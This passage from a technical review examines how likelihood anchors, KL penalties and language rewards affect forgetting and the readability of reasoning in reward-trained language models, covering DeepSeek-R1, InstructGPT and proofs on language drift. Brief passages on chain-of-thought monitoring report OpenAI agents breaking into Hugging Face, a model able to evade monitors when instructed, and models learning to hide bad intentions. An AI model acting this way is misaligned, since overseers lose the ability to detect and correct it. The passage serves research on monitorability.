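3. Putting this back into the objective cancels log Z. The baseline's share of the objective becomes the average of −β log π(a₀) over baseline answers a₀, plus a constant.

The result is the DPO loss plus ηβ times an ordinary supervised loss on the baseline's answers, where η is the weight the adversary puts on lowering the model's score.

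The theorem bounds how far the theoretical version of this method can fall short of any competing model in true reward. This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of human comparisons. The proof assumes that the true reward is among the functions the adversary can pick, that rewards lie between 0 and some limit R, and that the comparisons cover the kinds of answers the competing model gives. The swap in the first step also requires the set of reward functions to be sufficiently regular. The bound contains the factor (1 + e^R)², which is about 22,000 when R is 5, so a useful guarantee could require an enormous number of comparisons.

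For anchoring, the theorem's most important condition is that the human comparisons also cover the baseline's answers. Liu and colleagues use the answers that people preferred as the baseline. The theorem supports a likelihood term on good answers, but it does not justify InstructGPT's use of web documents, which are not answers to anyone's prompt.

Liu and colleagues got encouraging but modest results when they added the supervised loss to DPO for two chat models with around 7 billion parameters each. The combined method kept the probability of the preferred answers much higher than DPO did, but the added loss trains that probability directly. GPT-4, acting as judge, favoured the combined method over DPO in 56% of comparisons for one model and 54% for the other. With only 150 comparisons per model, both results could be due to chance. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10,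 the gains were 0.10 and 0.23 points.

InstructGPT offers a rough test of whether pretraining text can serve as this guard. It can't on its own, judging by the poor human ratings when β was zero and pretraining text was still mixed in.

### Computation and inherited faults

Using eight pretraining documents per episode doubled InstructGPT's training time. Ouyang and colleagues also tried four, with the same γ, but the loss on pretraining text often rose throughout training, which means the model was moving away from the corpus despite a term in its objective meant to prevent this. They attribute the difference between four and eight documents to the gradient estimate, which improves with more text. In preliminary runs, using 32 documents led to better human ratings but took several times as long.

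Reward training with the mix used 60 petaflop/s-days of computation for the largest model, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. The pretraining text made training less sensitive to the learning rate. Without it, every run above a certain rate diverged. In ordinary fine-tuning with a fixed amount of new data, devoting a fraction ρ of the steps to replay multiplies the number of steps by 1/(1 − ρ), so a half-and-half mix doubles it.

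Faults in the pretraining text may be a more serious problem, because a likelihood term rewards the model for predicting whatever the text contains. Ouyang and colleagues warn that the mix may make undesirable behaviour more likely where the pretraining data contains it, and their results on TruthfulQA fit the warning. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite popular myths, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They tested three sizes of model with three styles of prompt, and the share of true answers was lower with the mix in all nine cases. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, the largest model's share was 71.2% with the mix and 75.5% without it. The smallest model's share fell from 54.6% without the mix to 29.7% with it, slightly below GPT-3's 31.2%.

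These figures came from an automatic scorer that, according to the paper, overstated the gains from reward training. But human judges agreed with the scorer that the smallest model with the mix did slightly worse than GPT-3.

KL penalties have a similar weakness, because they discourage a model from departing from its reference even where the reference is wrong. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a penalty that depends on whether an answer is correct, so that training can freely change the wrong ones. With a likelihood term, the remedy is to clean the corpus. Ouyang and colleagues suggest filtering out toxic text or adding synthetic instructions, and Moonshot's hand-picked examples go further. But a smaller, cleaner corpus also protects fewer of the model's abilities. InstructGPT's mix preserved the model's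 French because it was a random sample of the pretraining data, and a collection of model answers to English prompts might not have preserved it.

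## Reasoning models: readable examples before reward training

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made the reasoning of its R1 model easier to read by training it on a few thousand rewritten examples before reward training. But in a smaller model that started from these examples, language mixing still grew during reward training unless the reward discouraged it. In another experiment, an anchor stayed in the loss throughout reward training. This protected the variety of the model's solutions and its older skills, but the tests did not measure readability.

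### Why the wording is free

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), in which a program checks only the final answer. An unreadable chain of thought therefore gets the same reward as a clear one that leads to the same answer.

The chain of thought resembles a message in a sender-receiver game, except that one network is both sender and receiver. It writes the reasoning and then reads it, and each update changes how it does both. No frozen receiver keeps the words tied to their ordinary meanings, and Sullivan and Koller prove that the reward does not limit how far the words can drift from those meanings.

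Readable reasoning matters for safety because people and other models can check it for signs of bad behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its chain-of-thought monitoring system would probably have caught the break-in if it had been running.

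### Reward training without examples

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues first trained a pretrained 671-billion-parameter model on reward alone. They skipped supervised examples because they suspected human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the model marked off its working in the required format. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

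The output of the resulting model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. Most of the model's pretraining text was in those two languages. Sullivan and Koller question whether such mixing counts as language drift, since bilingual people also switch languages as they speak.

Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became frequent only after step 8,000. These words may be part of how the model learned to check its work. If so, an anchor that kept them rare would have done harm.

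R1-Zero's training included a KL penalty, but its weight was only 0.001, and Guo, Yang and colleagues replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps. Training therefore used 26 references, and only the first was the original pretrained model. This kind of penalty slows the model's drift from the pretrained model but doesn't limit how far it can eventually drift. They chose it to leave room for exploration over thousands of steps.

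### The readable seed

To build R1, the team went back to the pretrained model and trained it on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. People wrote little of this text from scratch. R1-Zero attempted each question several times, and programs kept the attempts that had correct answers and a readable format. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style. Another DeepSeek model then rewrote more of it in the same style, translating it into the language of the question where necessary, and people checked the results. The finished examples used "I", whereas R1-Zero had tended to write "we" or avoid the first person.

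This is close to a round of seeded iterated learning, in which a student imitates a reward-trained teacher. But DeepSeek removed the teacher's odd habits by filtering and rewriting its outputs, rather than relying on the student to lose them.

Reward training came next. The team then started again from the pretrained model, gave it supervised training on about 800,000 examples, and finished with another stage of reward training. About 600,000 of the examples were correct solutions from the model that had finished the first reward stage, and the rest covered other tasks, such as writing and translation. The table gives scores in percent.

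| Test | R1-Zero | After the seed | After first reward stage | After 800,000 examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
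| IF-Eval, following instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

A few thousand examples raised the pretrained model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, which was still 19 points below R1-Zero. The paper attributes this gap to the small number of examples, and reward training closed most of it.

The final R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions. The difference doesn't measure how much performance R1 lost by being made readable, because the two models' training also differed in other ways. For example, late in training R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens per answer, twice the limit in R1's first reward stage, and its performance jumped when its limit rose.

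### A reward for staying in one language

During reward training, R1 also received a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in its chain of thought that were in the target language. This was added directly to the other rewards. A correct answer was worth 1, so writing half the words in another language lowered the total reward by half the value of a correct answer.

Guo, Yang and colleagues tested this reward on a seven-billion-parameter model trained on the same seed examples. Without the reward, the model's language became steadily less consistent during training. With it, consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same, and coding scores fell slightly. The seed examples alone therefore didn't keep the model writing in one language, though the test doesn't measure whether the text made sense.

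The language reward can't measure that either. It gives a meaningless string of English words the full score and lowers the score of an English explanation that sensibly uses a Chinese technical term. R1's first reward stage followed the seed and included the language reward, but the paper still describes the output as "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". The team therefore filtered out chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code before reusing the solutions as training examples.

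R1's readability thus came from repeated intervention, just as the pairs in Lowe and colleagues' much smaller games needed repeated training on human captions.

### A seed compared with a lasting anchor

Seed examples affect reward training only through the model's starting point. When two ways of writing are equally successful, this can determine which one the model adopts, because it samples the familiar one more often and training therefore reinforces it more. The starting point can also make a strange but effective style so rare that the model never samples it during training.

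The initial readable examples stop protecting readability once the model finds a style that gets more reward. Suppose readable reasoning leads to the right answer 75% of the time and a private shorthand does so 80% of the time. If training optimizes only for reward, the best policy uses only the shorthand, whatever examples the model saw first.

Suppose the loss also includes a likelihood term of weight α on readable solutions to the same questions. By the earlier formula for messages that never appear in the data, the shorthand gets no probability if α is above 0.05, the gap in expected reward. At a weight of 0.01, the shorthand gets probability 1 − 0.01/0.05, or 80%. The stronger anchor keeps the solutions readable but lowers the model's accuracy by five points.

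A language reward, by contrast, scores whatever the model writes and needs no readable solution to copy. Shorthand with a fifth of its text in the wrong language loses 0.2 of the reward, far more than it gains in accuracy, but shorthand entirely in English loses nothing.

Davies and Bearman warn that penalising specific content in the chain of thought can teach a model to hide bad intentions instead of changing its behaviour. A likelihood term probably carries less of this risk because it targets the form of the text rather than what it says.

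### How far readability has lasted

Strange language has since appeared in the reasoning of several models. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage from OpenAI's GPT-5 that includes the line "Ear illusions". A comment on the forum essay *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes OpenAI's o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that this was an efficient code, since it repeats a word, and suggests that o3's style drifted because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person.

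It is harder to establish whether such text is useful to the model. Sullivan and Koller report that Jose (2025) found that reasoning models sometimes write illegible passages within otherwise valid reasoning, and that removing these passages considerably reduced performance. They conclude that the text still means something to the model.

A later test undermined part of this evidence. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, reran Jose's test of R1 on 100 science questions, with three answers to each, using a different company's copy of the model. GPT-4o scored the illegibility of the reasoning. The average score fell from 4.31 to 2.28, and no answer scored above 5, whereas a fifth of the original answers had scored 7 or more. Accuracy rose slightly, from 36.6% to 40.5%. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, the share of wrong answers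 fell from 78% to 48%.

Most likely, the first company was running R1 badly. Jose found the rerun convincing and accepted that some of the paper's claims were unsupported. R1 appears to be quite readable when run properly, at least on questions like these. But this result is evidence for its whole training process, including the language reward and the filtering, rather than for the seed alone.

The rerun didn't repeat the removal test. That test only compares illegible reasoning with missing reasoning, and Jose points out that a strange passage could help a model but still be worse than a clear one. Jose also took 100 samples for each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness. If that result holds, training could make reasoning more readable without making it less accurate.

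Other researchers measure legibility by how well a second model can follow the text. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) focus on whether weaker models can use a stronger model's reasoning. This matters if cheap models are to monitor expensive ones.

Sullivan and Koller used a related test on three small models trained to solve school mathematics problems. They cut each chain of thought short at various points and had other models guess the final answer from the fragment, without seeing the question. For two of the three models, the guessing models did worse with reasoning from the reward-trained version than from the supervised one, and for the third there was almost no difference. A lower score doesn't always mean stranger language, because the score also depends on how early the reasoning reveals the answer.

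Davies and Bearman propose a more direct measure of legibility, a score from 0 for unintelligible to 4 for easy to follow. A language model calibrated against human ratings would assign the scores. They report that Google DeepMind already publishes a measure of this kind, while other developers define legibility in their own ways. Scores from different companies are therefore hard to compare.

Recent statements from developers suggest that reasoning text is becoming harder to use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card (2026) describes the reasoning of its Mythos 5 model as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models. Google DeepMind, quoted by Davies and Bearman, calls monitoring Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models" but still describes its reasoning as legible and informative.

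OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, partly because Astra can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. An anchor on wording can't help with reasoning that a model never writes down. OpenAI's *Safety Overview GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the company has seen no evidence of hidden reasoning inside ordinary text, but that Astra could evade monitors when instructed to.

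### Rehearsing old answers during reward training

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, kept an anchor in the loss throughout RLVR, though their aim was to preserve variety and old skills. They did this because reward training often improves a model's first attempt at a problem but makes the model less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts.

Before reward training, their method has the starting model answer every training question eight times. The questions then fall into two groups:

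- On questions the model often gets wrong, training uses the reward alone.
- On questions it nearly always gets right, training uses no reward and instead minimises the KL from the starting model π₀ to the current model π.

The second loss is

E_{a~π₀}[log π₀(a|x) − log π(a|x)]

where *x* is a question and *a* an answer from the starting model. This is the usual supervised loss on stored answers, plus a constant, so it needs no copy of the starting model in memory. Li and colleagues call it a rehearsal mechanism, and note its resemblance to the pretraining mix in InstructGPT.

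The method stores only correct answers, so they are a biased sample. A model that perfectly minimized this loss would therefore always answer these questions correctly, while keeping the starting model's variety among correct answers.

The main experiment trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to write database queries. In the table, Bird is the dataset it trained on, Spider tests queries on other databases, and the last column averages six mathematics tests that allow 8 to 64 attempts. All figures are percentages. The last row uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two.

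| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| Reward alone (GRPO) | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reward and model-first KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Reward and rehearsal, data-first KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Reward and rehearsal, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

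The two directions of KL did equally well on Bird. Rehearsal was better on unfamiliar databases and much better on mathematics, where it preserved all of the starting model's ability.

This is surprising for a likelihood term, because the stored answers contained database queries and no mathematics. One possible reason is that the model had written those answers itself. That would fit with *RL's Razor*, which found a link between forgetting and unfamiliar training text.

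The comparison doesn't isolate the direction of KL, since rehearsal also uses stored answers and applies only to questions the model had mastered. Li and colleagues also tried several divergences that fall between the two directions. On Spider, scores rose steadily from 80.1% to 85.7% as the divergence approached data-first KL, so direction seems to matter there. On mathematics, even the model trained with the divergence furthest from data-first KL scored 57.9%, over nine points more than with the ordinary model-first penalty. Much of the mathematics gain may therefore come from rehearsing mastered questions, whatever the direction of KL.

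*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) traces the loss of variety to the reward. A model that splits its probability evenly between two correct solutions gets the same reward as one that always writes the first, so the reward does nothing to preserve the second, just as it does nothing to constrain the wording. This would explain why variety also fell in the runs without any KL term.

The drawbacks of rehearsal depend on how many questions it covers. When Li and colleagues applied it to all 8,958 questions alongside the reward, success within 16 attempts rose to 76.6% on Bird and 90.3% on Spider, the best results of any trained model in that comparison. But first-attempt success on Bird fell to 57.4%, below reward training alone. When they limited rehearsal to the 692 questions the starting model had answered correctly all eight times, success within 16 attempts was 73.5% on Bird and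 87.2% on Spider, and first-attempt success on Bird was 61.4%. They recommend this stricter rule, which requires generating eight answers per question before training but little extra computation afterwards.

Rehearsal doesn't always preserve all of a model's earlier ability. When the same Llama model trained on mathematics, its average score on seven mathematics tests, given many attempts, fell from 55.1% to 54.4% with data-first KL and to 51.8% with reward alone. Qwen2.5-Math, a stronger mathematics model, improved from 65.4% to 70.4% with rehearsal and to 67.7% without it.

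Another option is to mix supervised updates into reward training, as in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. Li and colleagues list several such methods among the remedies for lost variety.

A weakness of Li and colleagues' method is that it doesn't anchor the model's wording on difficult questions, where the model is most likely to need new behaviour. Sullivan and Koller associate new behaviour with new language. A likelihood term could cover these questions only if someone supplied readable solutions to problems the starting model can't yet solve. DeepSeek obtained such solutions by first training R1-Zero and then rewriting its reasoning.

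## A proof about drift under supervised and reward training

Sullivan and Koller define language drift as a KL divergence from human language to the model. They prove that a reward for correct answers allows unlimited drift, while supervised training keeps drift below a finite bound. They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. The proofs hold, but under this definition a model also drifts when its language becomes less varied or its answers improve. The proofs therefore don't show that a capable model's reasoning must become unreadable.

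### The definition

Given a prompt *x*, a model writes reasoning *z* and an answer *y*. Let π be the model's distribution over these pairs and P the distribution of what people would write. Drift is then

LD(π) = E_{x~P}[KL(P(·|x)‖π(·|x))]

This is data-to-model KL, so it equals the expected supervised loss on human text minus a constant. Nobody can compute P, but the proofs only require P to be fixed.

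Sullivan and Koller describe a training run as a sequence of checkpoints. They require that expected loss on D, the distribution that supplied the training text, never rises in supervised training, and that expected reward never falls in reward training. Any distribution that meets the condition counts as a checkpoint, even if gradient updates would never lead to it. The proofs also assume that texts have a maximum length and that P, D and every model give each possible text a nonzero probability.

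### Reward training has no upper limit

For each prompt, take the reasoning that people are least likely to write and pair it with the answer most likely to be correct. Call the policy that always writes this pair π*. Now mix it with the starting model π₀:

π_n = π₀/(n + 1) + π* · n/(n + 1)

The expected reward never falls below its starting value, because π* earns the highest possible reward. Texts with any other reasoning keep only 1/(n + 1) of their original probability, so drift grows without limit, roughly as log(n + 1).

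The proof uses strange reasoning as its example, but good English would work just as well. Suppose people write one particular clear solution 1% of the time. A model that writes it all but one time in a million, and otherwise writes the other human solutions in their usual proportions, has a drift of 13.6. A model that writes gibberish half the time and writes like a person the other half has a drift of only 0.69. A model that always writes the same perfect English sentence has infinite drift, because it assigns zero probability to everything else people write.

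The reward would also allow gibberish as long as the right answer followed, but Sullivan and Koller accept that their theorem shows only what the reward allows, not what it causes.

### The supervised bound can be very loose

A short argument gives the bound for supervised training. Let R be the largest ratio, over all prompts and texts, between the probability under P and the probability under D. It is finite because D gives every text some probability. Since −log π is never negative,

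E_P[−log π] ≤ R · E_D[−log π]

The right-hand side is R times the training loss, which never exceeds its starting value. Drift is the left-hand side minus the entropy of human text, so it is bounded too. Sullivan and Koller's proof is longer and first separates out the constant KL(P‖D), but their bound depends on ratios of the same kind.

These ratios can be very large because they multiply from word to word. If people are twice as likely as the training distribution to choose each word of a 100-word solution, R is at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A model that picked 100 words at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would have a drift of at most 1,151, so the bound can be too high to rule out random text.

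The training text doesn't have to be human either. Suppose one training text in a million is ordinary human writing and the rest are in a private code. A model that learned this mixture perfectly would have a drift of at most 13.8, even though people could read almost nothing it wrote.

The theorem is also about the expected loss over D, but a training program computes the loss on a finite sample. A model that memorised the sample could keep lowering its training loss while its drift grew without limit.

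A likelihood term on human solutions to the same prompts gives a much tighter limit. Suppose training maximises the reward plus α times the expected log-likelihood of those solutions, and this sum never falls below its starting value. The reward can rise by at most 1, so drift can rise by at most 1/α, which is 10 when α is 0.1. At the best policy, the earlier lower bound on each human text's probability implies that total drift is at most log(1 + 1/α), or about 2.4 for the same α.

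### A limit on drift costs some reward

By the third theorem, for any limit on drift, some higher limit allows a higher expected reward. The policy with the highest expected reward always gives the answer most likely to be correct. People sometimes give other answers, so this policy has infinite drift. Mixing a small share of it into the best policy within some limit ε raises the expected reward, and drift remains finite because every text keeps some probability. The mixture's drift must exceed ε, or the original policy would not have been the best within that limit.

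The infinite drift in this proof comes from the answers alone. The reasoning could stay exactly as people write it.

Sullivan and Koller don't establish how much drift a given level of success requires. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, derive a formula that fills this gap when every text is either correct or incorrect. If the original distribution succeeds with probability *s*, the smallest KL from it to a model that succeeds with probability *a* is

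s log(s/a) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − a))

The proof concerns a language model before and after training, but the algebra works for any original distribution, including P. The table gives the least drift from human language for two invented tasks.

| Model's success rate | People succeed 70% of the time | People succeed once in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.15 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.78 | 4.61 |
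| 99.9% | 1.46 | 6.91 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

The policy that achieves this minimum makes all correct human texts more likely by the same factor and all incorrect ones less likely by another factor. It writes only what a person might have written, and the correct texts keep the same proportions relative to each other as in human writing, as do the incorrect ones. So even near-perfect accuracy doesn't require unreadable reasoning. But training might not find this policy, especially when correct human solutions are so rare that the model may come across a strange correct solution first.

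Sullivan and Koller anticipate the objection about answers and reply that a change in the answers alone is still language drift. Their example is a frontier problem that people usually get wrong. A model that kept the usual human reasoning but answered correctly would be writing incorrect reasoning followed by correct answers, so the reasoning could no longer have its ordinary meaning.

That would be a problem for anyone monitoring the model. But the model could instead write correct reasoning that people rarely think of. A clear proof that one mathematician in a million would find is very improbable under P, but other mathematicians can still read it. The reply shows that a model must depart from typical human attempts at hard problems, but not that it must become harder to understand.

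Sullivan and Koller suggest that the theorem may explain why DeepSeek's reward for staying in one language lowered performance, though only the coding scores fell noticeably in that test. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment with another small model in which training on accuracy alone reduced language consistency to zero, and a consistency reward restored it with no loss of accuracy. This result is compatible with the theorem, which concerns the best reward any policy could achieve, because a real model is usually far enough below that maximum to improve both its language consistency and its accuracy.

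### Why reward training often stays close to the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal report an apparently opposite result in *RL's Razor*. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either supervised or reward training. They tried many settings for each method and used no KL penalty. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, reward training left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while supervised training lowered them.

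To find out why, they trained a small network to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even. The network answered by naming a digit, and any digit with the right parity counted as correct. Supervised training taught it one arbitrary labelling, such as 0 for every even digit, while reward training let it keep spreading its answers over several digits. KL from the original network accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about an older task, compared with 71% for the language models.

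A network trained on supervised labels chosen to be as close as possible to its original answers, while still being correct, forgot even less than one trained with reward. The advantage of reward training therefore came from the distribution it led to. In a comparison of four methods, the two that trained on the model's own samples kept it closer to the original than the two that used fixed examples. Learning from wrong answers as well as right ones made little difference.

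The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, reward training converges to the correct policy with the smallest KL(π‖π₀). Neural networks don't generally meet these conditions, as the researchers acknowledge.

These findings are compatible with Sullivan and Koller's theorems. The theorem about unlimited drift covers every sequence of checkpoints that the reward allows, while *RL's Razor* describes the ones that training tends to produce. The supervised bound is finite for a given training distribution, but no single bound covers all distributions. It is therefore consistent with Shenfeld and colleagues' claim that supervised training can take a model arbitrarily far from where it started.

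The two papers also measure distance from different reference points. *RL's Razor* used supervised solutions from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and from GPT-4o for science, while Sullivan and Koller used worked solutions written by people. Training on human solutions can move a model far from its original distribution while bringing it closer to human language.

The direction of KL also matters. Suppose a model π₀ is right half the time, and training produces a policy π by removing the wrong answers without changing the relative proportions of the right ones. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that, among policies that are always right, π has the smallest KL(π‖π₀), which here is log 2, or 0.69. But KL(π₀‖π) is infinite, because π gives zero probability to the wrong answers that π₀ can produce.

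Even the closest correct policy can be far from the original model in either direction of KL divergence. If the original model succeeds with probability *s*, the smallest possible KL(π‖π₀) at perfect accuracy is −log *s*, which is 13.8 nats for a success rate of one in a million.

A model may also be unable to represent the closest policy. Dymetman gives an example with sequences of three symbols, which count as correct if the first and last symbols match. Each symbol the model produced could depend only on the previous one, so the model couldn't learn the rule in general. With a penalty of weight 0.1 for moving away from the original model, the best policy found by training produced the same symbol three times in 97% of cases.

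Later studies also cast doubt on the idea that reward training, or training on a model's own text, reliably prevents forgetting:

- Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained vision-language models on a series of recent and less familiar tasks, and found severe forgetting even with reward training. Their analysis suggests that KL on a new task predicts forgetting only when the old and new tasks are similar.
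- Wang and colleagues trained a model on its own text, using as its teacher a copy that could see a correct solution. After four tasks in a row, its score on tool use had fallen from 48.9% to 9.9%, while ordinary reward training had improved every category. However, the self-taught model had ten times the learning rate, and *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found that learning rate affected forgetting more than whether a model trained on its own text.
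- In a small experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) measured almost the same drift after reward training as after a harsh supervised run. The supervised model kept only 83% of its earlier performance, while the reward-trained one forgot almost nothing.

### A test on school mathematics

Sullivan and Koller have their own explanation for why reward training only sometimes causes drift. If a model can already solve a task some of the time, training can make those solutions more frequent. Otherwise, the model has to discover new behaviour, and they suggest that new language arises as a side effect.

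Sullivan and Koller tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with three pretrained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (Qwen, Llama and Gemma). They trained each model by each method with five random seeds, for a total of 30 runs. Before training, the models tended to answer a problem and then make up new ones, so Sullivan and Koller counted correct first answers as well as correct final ones. By this count, Qwen already solved 61% of the problems before training, and about two thirds of its gain from reward training came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma solved very few problems at first, so the task was new to them.

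Sullivan and Koller measured legibility with the answer-guessing test described earlier, using three small chat models as readers. They plotted how often the guesses matched the writer's answer as the readers saw more of the reasoning, and calculated the area between the curves for the two methods. A negative area means the reward-trained model's reasoning was harder to follow. They then repeated the test with readers from other runs of the same model and method.

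| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after reward training | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to chat models | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility to chat models, at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Legibility to other runs | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Legibility to other runs, at similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

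The results fit the hypothesis, since reward training made reasoning harder to follow only in the two models for which the task was new. Llama and Gemma runs were also worse at following each other's reasoning after reward training than after supervised training. Sullivan and Koller take this as a sign that each run drifted in its own direction. If so, a second model trained on the same task might not be a reliable monitor.

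But Qwen is the only model that represents the familiar case, and it differs from the others in more than its knowledge of GSM8K. For example, it is larger and comes from a different developer. A better test would train the same model on an easy task and a hard one.

The published examples are much milder than the strange passages from frontier models. Reward-trained Llama wrote "2 - 25 = 23" when someone had two fewer jewels than 25, and gave $100 as the cost of a dog when that was the cost of grooming it. Sullivan and Koller see the dog example as a change in what the words refer to. It could also be an ordinary mistake by a weak model, since supervised Gemma made mistakes too, such as "10 - 15 = 5". Reward-trained Llama also often restated facts from the question before calculating anything, which would lower its legibility score by delaying the calculation.

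Sullivan and Koller checked that the models used their written reasoning. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length from another problem, its original answer became less likely in every run. They acknowledge that they tested only small models on one dataset, that their chat-model readers had probably drifted too, and that they did not experimentally test the theorem about what is lost by limiting drift.

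The experiment also differs from the theorems in measuring legibility, which depends on the text a model writes. The theorems' drift, LD(π), depends on the probability the model gives to text that people write. The rise in a model's loss on GSM8K's held-out solutions during reward training could be a closer measure, since it would estimate how much the model's drift had grown on this kind of problem.
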